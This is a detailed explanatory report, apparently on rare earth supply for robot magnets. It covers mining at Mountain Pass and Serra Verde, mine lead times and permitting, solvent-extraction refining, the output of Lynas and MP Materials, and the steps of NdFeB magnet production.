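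Serra Verde's output so far is small and uncertain. Johnston estimates that all of Brazil produced 2,000 tonnes in 2025, but *Serra Verde to boost output of scarce rare earths amid US deal* puts Serra Verde's rate at only about 100 tonnes a year in April 2026, while the company was upgrading the plant. *Serra Verde prevê alcançar produção de 6,4 mil toneladas de terras raras* (Kamenach, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company was still aiming for a rate of about 6,400 tonnes a year by 2027. That would be less than 2% of the world's mined tonnage but more than half of heavy rare earth supply outside China, according to a projection reported in Magnetics Magazine's *USA Rare Earth to Acquire Serra Verde for $2.8 Billion* for the heavy rare earth share.

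### How much ore a tonne takes

SRK's figures imply that a tonne of NdPr oxide takes about 111 tonnes of Mountain Pass ore. In the first nine months of 2025, each tonne of ore contained 84.5 kg of rare earth oxide, and flotation recovered 76% of it, or 64 kg. NdPr makes up 15.7% of the rare earths in the concentrate, or about 10 kg. SRK assumes that the separation plant recovers 89.7% of this, leaving 9 kg.

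| Material | Amount per tonne of NdPr oxide |
|---|---|
| Ore | 111 t |
| Tailings | 99 t |
| Concentrate | 11.4 t |
| Cerium oxide in the concentrate | 3.6 t |
| Lanthanum oxide in the concentrate | 2.3 t |
| NdPr oxide in the concentrate | 1.1 t |
| Samarium and heavier elements in the concentrate | 0.13 t |

The amount of ore needed per tonne of NdPr oxide will rise as the best ore runs out. Mountain Pass's remaining reserves average 5.9% rare earth oxide, and at that grade a tonne of NdPr oxide would take about 175 tonnes of ore and leave around 1,000 tonnes of waste rock. The quantities are still modest for a robot maker, because a robot with 3.25 kg of magnets needs the NdPr from about 120 kg of the ore mined today.

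Mountain Pass is a poor source of dysprosium. SRK gives no separate figure for dysprosium, but the five lightest elements it lists make up 99.7% of the rare earths. Johnston (2026), in *Yttrium*, estimates that yttrium makes up another 0.12%. That leaves 0.18% for dysprosium and eight other elements. Even if all of that were dysprosium, producing a tonne of dysprosium oxide would take about 8,700 tonnes of ore, and the real figure is probably several times higher. The 99.7% figure is somewhat uncertain, because SRK's breakdown of the concentrate shows more samarium and heavier elements than the older ore analyses do.

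If clay contains 0.1% rare earth oxide, 3% of that oxide is dysprosium oxide, and 60% is recovered, a tonne of clay yields 18 grams of dysprosium oxide. These are round numbers chosen for illustration. At that yield, a tonne of dysprosium oxide takes about 56,000 tonnes of clay. The dysprosium in one robot would take 3.6 tonnes of clay, 30 times the weight of ore needed for its NdPr. Clay mining is still worthwhile because the material is easy to dig or leach and dysprosium oxide sold for $239 a kilogram in 2025 (Johnston 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*).

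Alden's robot contains 16 times as much NdPr as dysprosium, whereas Mountain Pass ore contains at least 90 times as much. A domestic magnet industry supplied only by Mountain Pass would run short of dysprosium long before it ran short of NdPr, unless it could make magnets without heavy rare earths. At the same assumed 3%, Serra Verde's planned output would contain enough dysprosium for almost three million robots a year.

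### How long a new mine takes

A mining company first has to find a deposit and drill enough holes to establish its size and grade. Ye and Burch estimate that only one exploration project in a hundred leads to a mine. The company then carries out a feasibility study, which sets out the pit design, processing method and costs. For rare earths, this includes a lot of laboratory work because each deposit needs its own processing method.

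The company also needs permits. On US federal land, it submits a plan of operations, and agencies often take years to accept the plan as complete. *Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024), an S&P Global study, cites a government estimate that the environmental impact statement then takes about four years. Lenders usually want permits and offtake agreements, in which buyers promise to purchase the mine's output, before they finance construction.

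Bonakdarpour and colleagues break down the time it took to develop 127 mines worldwide that opened between 2002 and 2023. On average, discovery, exploration and studies took 11.9 years, the decision to build another 1.5, and construction up to first production 2.3, for a total of 15.7 years. The sample includes only gold, copper, nickel, zinc and silver mines, so it is not direct evidence about rare earths.

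The widely quoted figure of 29 years for a mine in the United States comes from the same study. The table shows how much such figures depend on which mines analysts count. Its last two rows come from a more recent S&P Global analysis, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026).

| Sample | Number of mines | Average time from discovery to production |
|---|---|---|
| World, opened 2002–2023 | 127 | 15.7 years |
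| United States, opened 2002–2023 | 3 | 13 years |
| United States, including mines not yet open | 13 | 29 years |
| World, discovered and opened 1990–2025 | 203 | 14 years |
| World, including mines not yet open | 232 | 16 years |

The American average of 29 years is based on 13 projects, ten of which had not produced anything. Bonakdarpour and colleagues assumed a 2030 opening for projects with no planned date. The ten unopened projects must average about 34 years for the overall average to be 29. The National Mining Association, the industry's lobby group, supported the study but supplied no data.

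Neither American figure is a good forecast. The 13-year average leaves out every project that stalled, and none of its three mines is on federal land, where permits are hardest to get. The 29-year average counts all the time since discovery, including years when nobody was trying to build. One of its unopened projects is a lithium deposit in Nevada that geologists found in 1978, long before electric cars created a large market for lithium. On the other hand, the average assumes that these projects will open in 2030, and some may never open.

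Manalo's finding that lead times for unopened mines are five times as long as those of the 1990s should also be read with caution. The study covers mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened during the 1990s must have done so within ten years of discovery.

A government in a hurry would start with a deposit that companies have already explored and studied. The remaining stages, the decision to build and construction, take an average of 3.8 years worldwide. An environmental review would add two years, for a total of about six, if nobody sues and there are no gaps between the steps.

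A mine can also take years to reach full production after it opens. Serra Verde opened in 2024 after 14 years of development, according to Ye and Burch, and will not reach its planned output until 2027, even if it keeps to its current schedule. When the mine opened, all its output through at least 2027 was due to go to China, but in November 2026 it began deliveries under a 15-year contract with a buyer financed by the US government, according to Bezerra's *Mineradora Serra Verde inicia entrega de terras raras aos EUA* (2026).

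### Faster permits

The United States has tried to shorten federal permitting. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 set a two-year deadline for most environmental impact statements. In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures for energy and mineral projects, with a target of about 28 days. The next month, the Supreme Court ruled that judges should defer more to agencies on the scope of environmental reviews, which makes approvals harder to overturn.

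The Resolution copper project in Arizona faces many obstacles that these reforms don't address. Geologists discovered the deposit in 1995, and Native American tribes consider the land above it sacred. In March 2026 an appeals court allowed the company to acquire the land, and the project's final environmental impact statement has been approved. The project still needs Arizona permits for water, air and tailings, and may face lawsuits. The ore is also a kilometre underground. Manalo reports that production could start in the mid-2030s, and even an instant federal review would now make little difference to that date.

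Faster reviews help most when a project has finished its studies, has funding and is waiting only for a federal decision. They cannot replace drilling or pilot tests. A project on private land may not need the full federal process.

### Mountain Pass, from leader to restart

The Mountain Pass mine began production in 1952 and made the United States the world's leading rare earth producer through the 1970s and into the 1980s. By 1986, Chinese producers, with lower costs and looser environmental rules, had overtaken it. Mining stopped in 2002 after prices fell and the owner struggled to renew its operating licence.

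Ye and Burch write that the mine stayed shut until 2018, but SRK's production records show output of separated rare earths from 2009 to 2015. Molycorp owned the mine in those years and borrowed heavily to rebuild the site after China restricted exports in 2010 and prices soared. Prices then collapsed, Molycorp struggled to bring the new plant up to its planned output, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2015. MP Materials' founders bought the mine in 2017, and it was producing concentrate again the next year.

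That restart took about three years from bankruptcy to production, far less than any average for new mines. The buyers already had a mapped orebody, a pit, a mill, roads, power and most of the permits. The bankruptcy also shows that a technically sound mine can still fail when prices drop, a risk that faster permits do not reduce.

MP Materials (2026) reports that Mountain Pass produced 12,983 tonnes of rare earth oxide in concentrate in the first quarter of 2026, along with 917 tonnes of separated NdPr oxide. A year at that rate would supply enough NdPr for about 3.4 million robots, assuming no losses in magnet factories and no demand from other industries. The concentrate contained more than twice as much NdPr as the company separated, because its separation plant was still increasing output. The mine has permits to operate until 2042. SRK's plan runs to 2053 but depends on permission to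 enlarge the pit.

### Tailings and by-products

Some rare earths have already been mined but remain in tailings. Mountain Pass lost about 30% of the rare earths in its ore to tailings in 2024. Subtracting the concentrate from the ore gives about 690,000 tonnes of tailings containing nearly 20,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide. That is a grade of 2.9%, above the 2.5% minimum at which SRK's plan treats fresh rock as ore. Better recovery lowered the grade of new tailings to about 2.4% in the first nine months of 2025.

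The present storage area holds around 4.8 million tonnes. If the average grade is 2.5%, an assumption based on these recent figures, it contains about 120,000 tonnes of rare earth oxide, more than two years of the mine's current output. A company that reprocessed it would not need to explore, blast or dig a new pit, and the material is already ground.

Tailings contain the grains that flotation did not recover, often because they are too fine or still attached to other minerals. Recovering them would take finer grinding, different reagents or direct leaching with acid, and the company would have to test the method and find room for the new waste. Tailings could still add supply sooner than a new mine, though it is hard to say how much would be profitable. At Mountain Pass, the tailings would also be as short of dysprosium as the ore.

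Mines that produce other materials can also supply heavy rare earths. Companies in the southeastern United States mine heavy mineral sands mainly for titanium and zirconium, and can separate monazite from the same sand. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists a mine in Georgia alongside Mountain Pass as a source of US rare earths in 2025. In Florida, the monazite concentrate also contains xenotime, a mineral rich in yttrium and heavy rare earths. Recovering these minerals requires no new mine, but monazite contains thorium, so a buyer must have a licence to handle radioactive waste.

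## Separating and refining rare earths

Alden estimates that mines outside China and Myanmar produce about 16 million kg of NdPr a year, but refineries outside China produce only about 7.8 million kg. At 0.92 kg per robot, the mined amount would be enough for 17 million robots and the refined amount for 8.5 million. In recent years, mining companies in the United States and allied countries have sent as much as 90% of their rare earths to China for processing, according to an article by Nguemgaing and Collins republished by InvestMacro.

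Refineries usually sell rare earth oxides at a purity of 99% or more. Extracting the rare earths from the mineral is fairly ordinary chemistry, but separating them from one another takes most of the tanks, chemicals and time.

### Cracking, leaching and removing impurities

A refinery first breaks down the mineral, a step called cracking. For monazite, which is a phosphate, the refinery usually mixes the concentrate with strong sulphuric acid and bakes it in a rotating kiln at several hundred degrees. The acid turns the rare earth phosphates into sulphates, which the refinery then dissolves in water, a step called leaching.

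Bastnaesite, a carbonate that also contains fluorine, is easier to break down. Roasting drives off carbon dioxide, and hydrochloric acid then dissolves most of the rare earths. Roasting in air also changes the cerium into a form that barely dissolves in dilute acid, so plants can filter most of it out. At Mountain Pass, removing the cerium early roughly halves the material that later steps handle.

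The solution still contains iron, aluminium, thorium and other impurities. The plant adds a mild alkali such as magnesia, which turns the iron and thorium into solids while the rare earths stay dissolved. Adding too little leaves impurities in the product, and adding too much causes some rare earths to be lost with the waste. The purified solution can go straight to separation, or the plant can turn it into a mixed rare earth carbonate, a powder that is easy to transport. Lynas makes such a powder at Kalgoorlie in Western Australia and separates the rare earths in it at Kuantan in Malaysia.

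### How solvent extraction works

Each rare earth ion is only about 1% smaller than the one before it in the periodic table, and solvent extraction uses this small difference. The solvent is typically kerosene containing an extractant, an oily acid that gives up hydrogen ions and binds a metal ion in their place:

RE³⁺ (in water) + 3HA (in solvent) ⇌ REA₃ (in solvent) + 3H⁺ (in water)

RE stands for any rare earth and HA for the extractant. Smaller, heavier ions bind more tightly to the extractant, so they move into the solvent more readily. Adding acid to the water pushes the reaction to the left, so operators can use acidity to control how much metal moves.

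The reaction takes place in a mixer-settler. A stirrer in the first chamber mixes solvent and water, and the mixture flows into a long, shallow tank, where the solvent floats to the top. A plant connects many mixer-settlers in a row, with the solvent flowing one way and the water the other. In the first part of the row, the solvent picks up metal. In the next part, dilute acid washes out most of the lighter metal that the solvent picked up along with the heavier one. Stronger acid then removes the heavier metal, and the solvent returns to the start.

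Chemists measure how well one tank separates two metals by the separation factor. For each metal, they divide its concentration in the solvent by its concentration in the water to get its distribution ratio, D. The separation factor, β, is the larger ratio divided by the smaller:

β = D(A) / D(B)

If the separation factor β is 1.5 and the water holds equal amounts of A and B, the metal in the solvent is 60% A and 40% B. A factor of 1 means no separation. Neodymium and praseodymium are among the hardest neighbouring rare earths to separate, with a factor of around 1.5 in common extractants. This is one reason refiners sell them as a mixture.

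### The minimum number of stages

Under ideal conditions, each stage multiplies the ratio of A to B by β. Suppose a plant wants two products, one with 99% A and the other with 99% B. The ratio of A to B has to rise from 1:99 at one end of the row to 99:1 at the other, a 9,801-fold change. After N stages the ratio has changed by β multiplied by itself N times. Solving for N gives the minimum number of stages:

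N = ln[(purity ratio of one product) × (purity ratio of the other)] / ln β

The purity ratio is the wanted metal divided by the unwanted one, or 99 for a 99% product. The top of the fraction is ln(99 × 99) = 9.19. At a factor of 1.5, the bottom is 0.405 and N is 22.7, rounded up to 23 stages. At a factor of 2.5, the bottom is 0.916 and N is about 10.

| Purity of both products | Minimum stages at β = 1.5 | Minimum stages at β = 2.5 |
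|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 34 | 15 |
| 99.99% | 45 | 20 |

Each tenfold cut in impurities, such as going from 99% to 99.9% purity, adds 11 stages at the lower separation factor and 5 at the higher one. A more selective extractant therefore greatly reduces the equipment needed, particularly for the rare earths that are most alike chemically.

### Why real plants need more stages and months to settle

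The formula assumes that the plant returns everything that reaches the ends of the row, which gives the best possible separation but no product. When operators take product out, each stage separates less, so the row must be longer. They can compensate by recycling more of the metal, but this requires larger tanks and more acid. Solvent and water also never separate perfectly in the settlers, and the composition of the feed varies.

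A single row also makes only one cut, so separating six elements takes five rows. If each row had 50 stages, a number chosen for illustration, the plant would have 250 mixer-settlers to build, fill and keep in balance.

Filling the tanks with the right mixture takes a long time, especially for scarce elements. MP Materials designed its new heavy rare earth circuit at Mountain Pass to produce about 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year, or 0.55 tonnes a day. If a row of 50 tanks, each 10 cubic metres, held an average of 40 kg of the two metals per cubic metre in normal operation, it would contain 20 tonnes, or more than five weeks of feed at the full rate. A second row cannot settle until the first supplies it with a steady feed, so starting up three such rows in sequence would take more than three months even if nothing went wrong.

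Mistakes are also slow to correct. A wrong acid concentration in one tank affects others along the row, and operators may have to run impure product through the row again. Michael Rosenthal, chief operating officer of MP Materials, warned that minor disruptions in separation circuits can have effects lasting several weeks (Griffin, 2026, *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

### From solution to oxide

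After separation, the plant adds oxalic acid or a carbonate to each purified solution, and the rare earth settles out as a solid. Workers filter and wash the solid, then fire it in a kiln at around 1,000°C, which drives off carbon dioxide and water and leaves an oxide powder.

Customers have requirements beyond purity, such as the powder's grain size, and they have to qualify a new supplier's oxide. In August 2026, a Japanese magnet maker, one of the largest outside China, approved terbium oxide from the American company Energy Fuels (Smith, 2026, *"Heavy" Rare Earths Produced by Energy Fuels Qualified for Use*). Lynas began producing samarium oxide in March 2026 and expected to fill its first orders in the September quarter, after customers had tested the material.

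### Chemicals, waste and people

Each rare earth ion that enters the solvent releases three hydrogen ions, and the plant has to neutralise them or extraction stops. The theoretical minimum for each kilogram of neodymium oxide is 0.7 kg of sodium hydroxide for extraction and 0.65 kg of hydrogen chloride to return the metal to water. Together they leave about 1 kg of salt. Actual consumption is several times higher, because much of the metal moves back and forth between solvent and water before it leaves the row. A refinery therefore needs a large, steady supply of acid and alkali, and a way to dispose of very salty water. An electrolysis plant can convert some of the salt back into acid and alkali.

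Cracking monazite also requires sulphuric acid. Lynas expected conflict in the Middle East to raise its sulphuric acid and transport costs (Quartr, *Lynas Rare Earths (LYC) Q3 2026 earnings summary*, 2026).

Thorium waste can determine whether a refinery is allowed to operate. In March 2026, Malaysia renewed the operating licence of Lynas's plant for ten years, after a series of three-year licences. Lynas must continue researching how to extract thorium from its residues and how to recycle them. Refining also has a poor environmental record in the United States. Nguemgaing and Collins report that pipelines at Mountain Pass leaked radioactive wastewater into the Mojave Desert in the 1980s and 1990s.

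Experienced staff may be harder to find than chemicals. Operators have to use samples and flow readings to recognise which tank has drifted out of balance, and they learn this mostly by running a plant. Nguemgaing and Collins write that American mining and mineral engineering programmes produce only a few hundred graduates a year, and that many of the teachers are close to retirement. Companies outside China also can't easily hire from the largest pool of specialists, because China has restricted the movement of its experts and refining technology to foreign projects.

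### Chromatography and other newer methods

Some companies hope to replace long rows of tanks with chromatography. They pump the mixed solution through a column of resin beads, and each rare earth sticks to the beads with slightly different strength. A second liquid then washes the rare earths out one after another. A column can fit the equivalent of many mixing stages into a small space, so the products can be extremely pure.

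*Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes resin columns as well suited to laboratories and small, valuable products but generally not to large-scale production. The columns mostly work in batches and at low flow rates. The resins are expensive and need frequent regeneration, and a large plant would have to manage hundreds or thousands of cycles across several elements. Solvent extraction uses more chemicals but is much easier to scale up, so it remains the standard method.

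These objections matter less for heavy rare earths than for NdPr, because robots need much smaller amounts of the heavy elements, which also sell for more per kilogram. Chromatography could be useful for separating heavy rare earths even if it never becomes competitive for light ones.

USA Rare Earth plans to extract rare earths at Round Top in Texas by trickling acid through heaps of very low-grade ore. CSIS says the method would require large amounts of acid and might not recover rare earths consistently at commercial scale. It would also produce a mixture that still needs to be separated.

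### Lynas and the slow ramp-up of a working refinery

Lynas, the largest rare earth producer outside China, recently completed a A$1.5 billion expansion that included a larger plant at Mount Weld and a new one at Kalgoorlie. It aims to produce 10,500 tonnes of NdPr oxide a year, according to Quartr. In the year to June 2026 it produced 7,260 tonnes, 69% of that target, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

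The table shows why output fell short. It draws on Lynas Rare Earths' quarterly reports for the periods ended 31 December 2025, 31 March 2026 and 30 June 2026, all published in 2026.

| Quarter | NdPr oxide | Dysprosium and terbium | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 2,003 t | 9 t | – |
| October–December 2025 | 1,404 t | 26 t | Power disruptions, maintenance in Malaysia |
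| January–March 2026 | 1,996 t | 8 t | Change of process at Kalgoorlie |
| April–June 2026 | 1,857 t | 19 t | Impure concentrate, faults in water recycling |

The impure concentrate shows how a small change at the mine can affect the whole chain. Lynas had replaced a moveable crusher at Mount Weld with a fixed one, which made it harder to control which ore went into the mill, and the ore itself also varied. As a result, more impurities reached the concentrate, which slowed cracking and leaching at both Kalgoorlie and Kuantan. The company finished less oxide, though not for lack of separation tanks.

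Lynas's NdPr output recovered to 2,082 tonnes in the September quarter, according to International Business Times' *Lynas Shares Reverse Early Slide to Close Up 4%* (2026). At that rate, Lynas would produce 79% of its target in a year. However, the company planned to close the Malaysian plant for about a month in the December quarter for maintenance, and the Kalgoorlie plant for two weeks while the local utility upgraded the power network.

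### How many robots Lynas's heavy rare earths would cover

Lynas produced 62 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium in the year to June 2026, including 27 tonnes in the first half of 2026. If these are tonnes of oxide, the form the company sells, the year's output contained about 54 tonnes of metal. If that were all dysprosium, it would be enough for about 950,000 robots at 57 g each. The 27 tonnes would be enough for about 410,000.

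Lynas does not give separate figures for dysprosium and terbium. If terbium made up the same share as in world sales, the year's output would cover almost 1.3 million robots, because magnets need less terbium than dysprosium for the same effect. If all the metal were dysprosium, the year's output would cover about 1.5 million robots with 2 kg of magnets each, but only 680,000 with 4.5 kg each. These figures do not account for metal lost in magnet factories.

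An agreement signed in March 2026 reserves half of Lynas's heavy rare earth oxides for Japanese industry, and Lynas will supply up to 75% of these oxides to Japan. If Japan takes the full 75%, the rest would be enough for about 240,000 robots a year, but carmakers and defence companies want it too. The electric cars sold in 2025 needed about 20 times as much heavy rare earth as Lynas produced in the year to June.

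Lynas is also building a larger heavy rare earth plant in Malaysia. It announced the project in October 2025 and expects to produce gadolinium in the second half of 2027 and yttrium in early 2028. The estimated cost has risen from A$180 million to A$294 million. Lynas attributes the increase to extra equipment needed to meet customers' specifications, the higher price of equipment from outside China, and geopolitical tension.

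Lynas had also planned a heavy rare earth plant in Texas. In March 2026, it signed a letter of intent under which the US government would spend about $96 million over four years on oxides from Lynas's existing plants, using money previously set aside for the Texas plant. The government would get material sooner, but the separation would take place abroad.

### MP Materials' separation work

Separation at Mountain Pass is still speeding up. MP Materials (2025) reported 721 tonnes of NdPr oxide for the third quarter of 2025, 51% more than a year earlier. Production dipped to 840 tonnes in the second quarter of 2026, according to MP Materials (2026), but Griffin reports that it reached 1,018 tonnes in the third quarter, more than double the output two years earlier. For parts of that quarter, the plant ran at over 450 tonnes a month, equivalent to over 5,400 tonnes a year.

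The heavy rare earth circuit is newer. MP Materials was still installing its dozens of mixer-settlers in November 2025, according to AlphaStreet's record of its earnings call. A year later the first circuits were running, and the company expected commercial-scale production of dysprosium and terbium before the end of 2026. Samarium and gadolinium are due in the first half of 2028. The planned 200 tonnes a year of dysprosium and terbium would be over three times Lynas's recent output and enough for about three million robots, again counting all of it as dysprosium oxide. MP Materials intends to use the material mainly in its own magnets, including those for electric cars.

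Finding enough feed could be harder than operating the separation circuit, which would process about 3,000 tonnes of feed a year. Based on SRK's breakdown, the concentrate Mountain Pass now produces contains only about 950 tonnes a year of samarium and heavier elements. The gap may be smaller if the 3,000 tonnes includes water or other material. MP Materials also has several hundred tons in stock, although it sold part of its stockpile to another customer in the third quarter. Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025) reports that the company planned from the start to buy additional ore from third parties. Producing the full 200 tonnes a year therefore probably depends on new heavy rare earth mines as well as the refinery.

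### New refineries take longer

Adding a circuit to a working refinery can take a year or two, because the site already has acid supply, waste storage, permits and staff. A new refinery has to establish all of these. Nguemgaing and Collins write that going from investment decision to production can take a decade.

Iluka Resources' refinery at Eneabba in Western Australia is the most advanced large example. Iluka approved the project in 2022. In October 2026 the refinery was 65% complete, according to International Business Times' *Iluka Shares Rise 8% as Mineral Sands Miner Hits Rare Earths Milestones* (2026), and the company had spent A$1.237 billion of its A$1.7–1.8 billion budget. Once finished, Eneabba will be one of the few refineries outside China able to produce both light and heavy rare earths, but it will still have to go through the same ramp-up as Lynas's and MP Materials' plants.

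Other projects are further behind. CSIS lists Ucore Rare Metals' separation plant in Louisiana, which has $18.4 million in US defence funding, and a planned refinery in Saudi Arabia, in which the US defence department would finance a 49% stake. MP Materials chief executive Jim Litinsky has said that most of the rare earth projects now seeking investors would fail at almost any price. He has an interest in discouraging competitors, but CSIS also expects some projects never to reach commercial scale.

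### How much of the refining gap existing plants could close

Alden's figure of 7.8 million kg (7,800 tonnes) of refined NdPr comes from Lynas's and MP Materials' 2025 reports and is out of date. In the first nine months of 2026, the two companies produced 8,710 tonnes of NdPr oxide, a rate of about 11,600 tonnes a year. Alden's figure appears to count metal, not oxide. Oxide is about 85% metal by weight, so the 2026 rate is roughly 9,900 tonnes of metal a year, about a quarter more than Alden's figure.

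If Lynas reached its target and MP Materials matched its best monthly rate all year, the two would produce about 13,500 tonnes of metal. Mines outside China and Myanmar would then produce about 2,500 tonnes a year more than the refineries, compared with more than 8,000 in Alden's figures. Most of the NdPr refining gap could therefore close without a new refinery if the existing plants run reliably and mine output stays the same.

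## Making metal, alloy and magnets

More rare earth oxide from outside China helps a robot maker only if someone outside China can also turn it into magnets. A metal plant first has to remove the oxygen from the oxide. A magnet factory then has to build the magnet's internal structure through a long series of steps while keeping oxygen out.

### From oxide to metal

Steelmakers use carbon to strip the oxygen from iron ore, but neodymium binds oxygen too tightly for that to work well, so plants use electricity. The usual cell is a pot of molten fluoride salts at about 1,050°C, slightly above neodymium's melting point. Workers add oxide, which dissolves in the salt, and a current passes between a graphite anode and a tungsten cathode. Liquid metal forms at the cathode and drips into a collecting vessel. The oxygen combines with carbon from the anode and leaves as gas:

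2Nd₂O₃ + 3C → 4Nd + 3CO₂

Operators have to add the oxide at the right rate. If the salt contains too little oxide, the fluoride breaks down and the cell emits perfluorocarbons, greenhouse gases thousands of times as potent as carbon dioxide. If it contains too much, undissolved oxide sinks and contaminates the metal. Carbon from the anode can also get into the metal and later weaken the magnet.

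Producing neodymium metal takes three electrons per atom, so a kilogram requires at least 557 ampere-hours. For illustration, a cell that runs at 10,000 amperes and uses 75% of its current to produce metal would make about 320 kg a day, or 118 tonnes a year. About 85 such cells could process all the NdPr oxide that Lynas and MP Materials now produce.

Dysprosium melts at about 1,410°C, and at that temperature the salts used in electrolysis evaporate quickly. Plants therefore usually turn the oxide into a fluoride and heat it with calcium, which takes up the fluorine. They can also use electrolysis with an iron cathode to make a dysprosium-iron alloy, which melts at a lower temperature. The iron does no harm because the magnet is mostly iron.

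### Why few companies outside China make metal

China accounted for about 90% of this kind of metal refining in 2020, according to Argus Media's *MP Materials commences NdPr, NdFeB production* (2025). The number of cells required is modest, so the reasons for China's large share are probably more commercial than physical. A kilogram of NdPr metal takes about 1.2 kg of oxide, which costs about $120 at the roughly $100 per kilogram that Griffin gives for MP Materials' recent sales. The metal maker earns only a margin for converting the oxide, and a bad batch spoils expensive oxide. It also needs magnet factories as customers, and the United States had hardly any until recently.

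Metal production outside Asia has expanded somewhat. Sanderson counted a single producer there, but Manufacturing Dive reports that MP Materials began commercial production of NdPr metal in Fort Worth, Texas, in January 2025. Companies have also earned revenue from metal before earning it from magnets. In 2025, all the revenue of MP Materials' magnet division came from precursor products, the materials that go into magnets, according to MP Materials (2026). EconoTimes' *USA Rare Earth Targets Stillwater Line 1b Addition for Q2 2027* (2026) reports that USA Rare Earth, which owns Less Common Metals, earned all its revenue in the first half of 2026 from metal-making.

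Phoenix Tailings, one of the smaller producers, extracts rare earths from mine waste, recycled magnets and disk drives, and makes metal in an office park in Exeter, New Hampshire. *America's $500 million bet on rare earths* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026) put its capacity in August 2026 at about 200 kg a year, less than the cell described above would make in a day. The company expected to reach 5 tonnes within three months and 120 tonnes in 2027 or 2028.

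The Pentagon is lending Phoenix Tailings $500 million for a new plant that will both separate rare earths and make metal. Construction should take 14 to 18 months, so counting from August 2026, it would finish between October 2027 and February 2028. The 120 tonnes therefore probably refers to the new plant. If all 120 tonnes were NdPr, that would be enough for about 130,000 robots before factory losses.

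But 120 tonnes of NdPr would sell for perhaps $15 million a year, which could hardly justify a loan of that size. The plant will also make dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and samarium, which is used in heat-resistant magnets for missiles. The company estimates that the US defence sector needs 50 to 100 tonnes of samarium a year. The loan may therefore help weapons production more than robot production, unless Phoenix Tailings expands its NdPr output well beyond 120 tonnes a year.

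### Remanence, coercivity and heat grades

Remanence is the magnetic field, measured in tesla, that remains in a magnet after the magnetising field is removed. It largely determines how much torque a motor produces per ampere. Coercivity is the opposing field needed to reduce the magnetisation to zero, and it determines how well the magnet resists demagnetisation by heat and strong currents in the coils.

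A magnet's remanence and its resistance to demagnetisation both depend on its internal structure. An NdFeB magnet consists of Nd₂Fe₁₄B crystals, called grains, that are a few micrometres across. Each grain is easiest to magnetise along one axis. Remanence is highest when the grains fill nearly all the space and their axes point the same way. A thin neodymium-rich film between the grains stops a reversal of magnetisation in one grain from spreading to its neighbours. Nd₂Fe₁₄B is only 26.7% neodymium by weight, but magnets contain about 30% rare earths because the extra goes into the film.

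A magnet's name gives its strength and its heat grade. In N42SH, for example, 42 is the maximum energy product in megagauss-oersteds, which corresponds to a remanence of about 1.3 tesla, and SH is the heat grade. The table lists the usual minimum coercivity for each heat grade, converted to tesla.

| Heat grade | Minimum coercivity at 20°C | Nominal temperature limit |
|---|---|---|
| N (standard) | 1.2 T | 80°C |
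| M | 1.4 T | 100°C |
| H | 1.7 T | 120°C |
| SH | 2.0 T | 150°C |
| UH | 2.5 T | 180°C |
| EH | 3.0 T | 200°C |
| AH | 3.5 T | 230°C |

Coercivity typically falls by about 0.6% of its room-temperature value per degree. At 120°C, an H-grade magnet therefore has a coercivity of about 0.7 tesla and a standard magnet about 0.5 tesla, while remanence has fallen by only about 12%. If the opposing field exceeds the remaining coercivity, the magnetisation of some grains reverses and stays reversed after the motor cools, which leaves the joint permanently weaker. The temperature limits are only a guide, because a thin magnet demagnetises itself more easily than a thick one.

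### From alloy to powder

The factory melts NdPr, iron and boron together under argon at around 1,400°C and pours the melt onto a spinning, water-cooled copper wheel. This process, called strip casting, freezes the metal almost at once into flakes about 0.3 mm thick. Cooling the metal too slowly produces lumps of nearly pure iron, which lose their magnetism easily and are too tough to mill. If it cools too fast, the crystals are so small that each particle of the milled powder will contain several, pointing in different directions.

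Next, workers seal the flakes in a vessel and let in hydrogen. The alloy absorbs the gas and swells, especially in the neodymium-rich layers between the crystals, and the flakes crack along those layers into a coarse powder. Heating the powder under vacuum removes most of the hydrogen. Excess hydrogen left behind can crack the magnet when it escapes later. A hydrogen leak can also cause an explosion.

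A jet mill then grinds the powder into particles of 3 to 5 micrometres. Fast streams of nitrogen throw the particles against one another, and a spinning wheel lets only the fine ones out. Ideally each particle is now a single crystal. Large particles lower the coercivity, and very small ones react too easily with air.

Oxygen is the main danger from here until the end of sintering. A kilogram of 3-micrometre powder has a surface area of about 270 square metres, so it can catch fire in air. Slower oxidation also ruins magnets, because each gram of oxygen ties up 6 grams of neodymium and a kilogram of alloy has a surplus of only about 33 grams. At 0.1% oxygen by weight, the magnet has lost nearly a fifth of the surplus, and at 0.55% it has lost all of it. Without the surplus, the film between the grains has gaps, the powder doesn't fuse properly, and coercivity drops. Factories therefore keep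 the powder under nitrogen or argon while they move, weigh and press it. A small leak in a seal can spoil a batch, and staff may not find out until they test the finished magnets.

### Pressing, sintering and heat treatment

A press fills a mould with powder and applies a magnetic field of around 2 tesla, which turns the particles until their axes line up. It then squeezes the powder into a fragile block. A magnet with randomly oriented grains has only half the remanence of a perfectly aligned one, and therefore about a quarter of the energy product. Particles cannot turn if they clump together or are packed too tightly before the field comes on.

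Sintering takes several hours in a vacuum furnace at 1,000 to 1,100°C. The neodymium-rich material melts, flows between the solid grains and pulls them together, and the block loses over 40% of its volume. Too low a temperature leaves pores, which reduces remanence, and too high a temperature makes some grains grow large, which reduces coercivity. The block also shrinks more along the direction of magnetisation than across it, so presses can rarely make a magnet in its final shape.

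The factory then reheats the block, often to about 900°C and then about 500°C. This spreads the neodymium-rich film evenly around the grains and can raise coercivity considerably. The best temperatures depend on the exact composition, including how much oxygen got in. Experienced factories found the settings for their own alloys and furnaces by trial and error, and a newcomer cannot simply copy them.

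### How grain-boundary diffusion saves dysprosium and terbium

Dysprosium or terbium atoms can replace neodymium in the crystals and make their magnetisation much harder to reverse. But both elements make the magnet more expensive, and they also weaken it because their magnetism points in the opposite direction to the iron's.

Magnetic reversal usually starts at the surface of a grain, so the interior doesn't need dysprosium. In grain-boundary diffusion, the factory cuts the magnet to size, coats it with a dysprosium or terbium compound and heats it to around 900°C for several hours. The heavy rare earth moves along the molten film between the grains and replaces neodymium in a thin outer shell of each grain.

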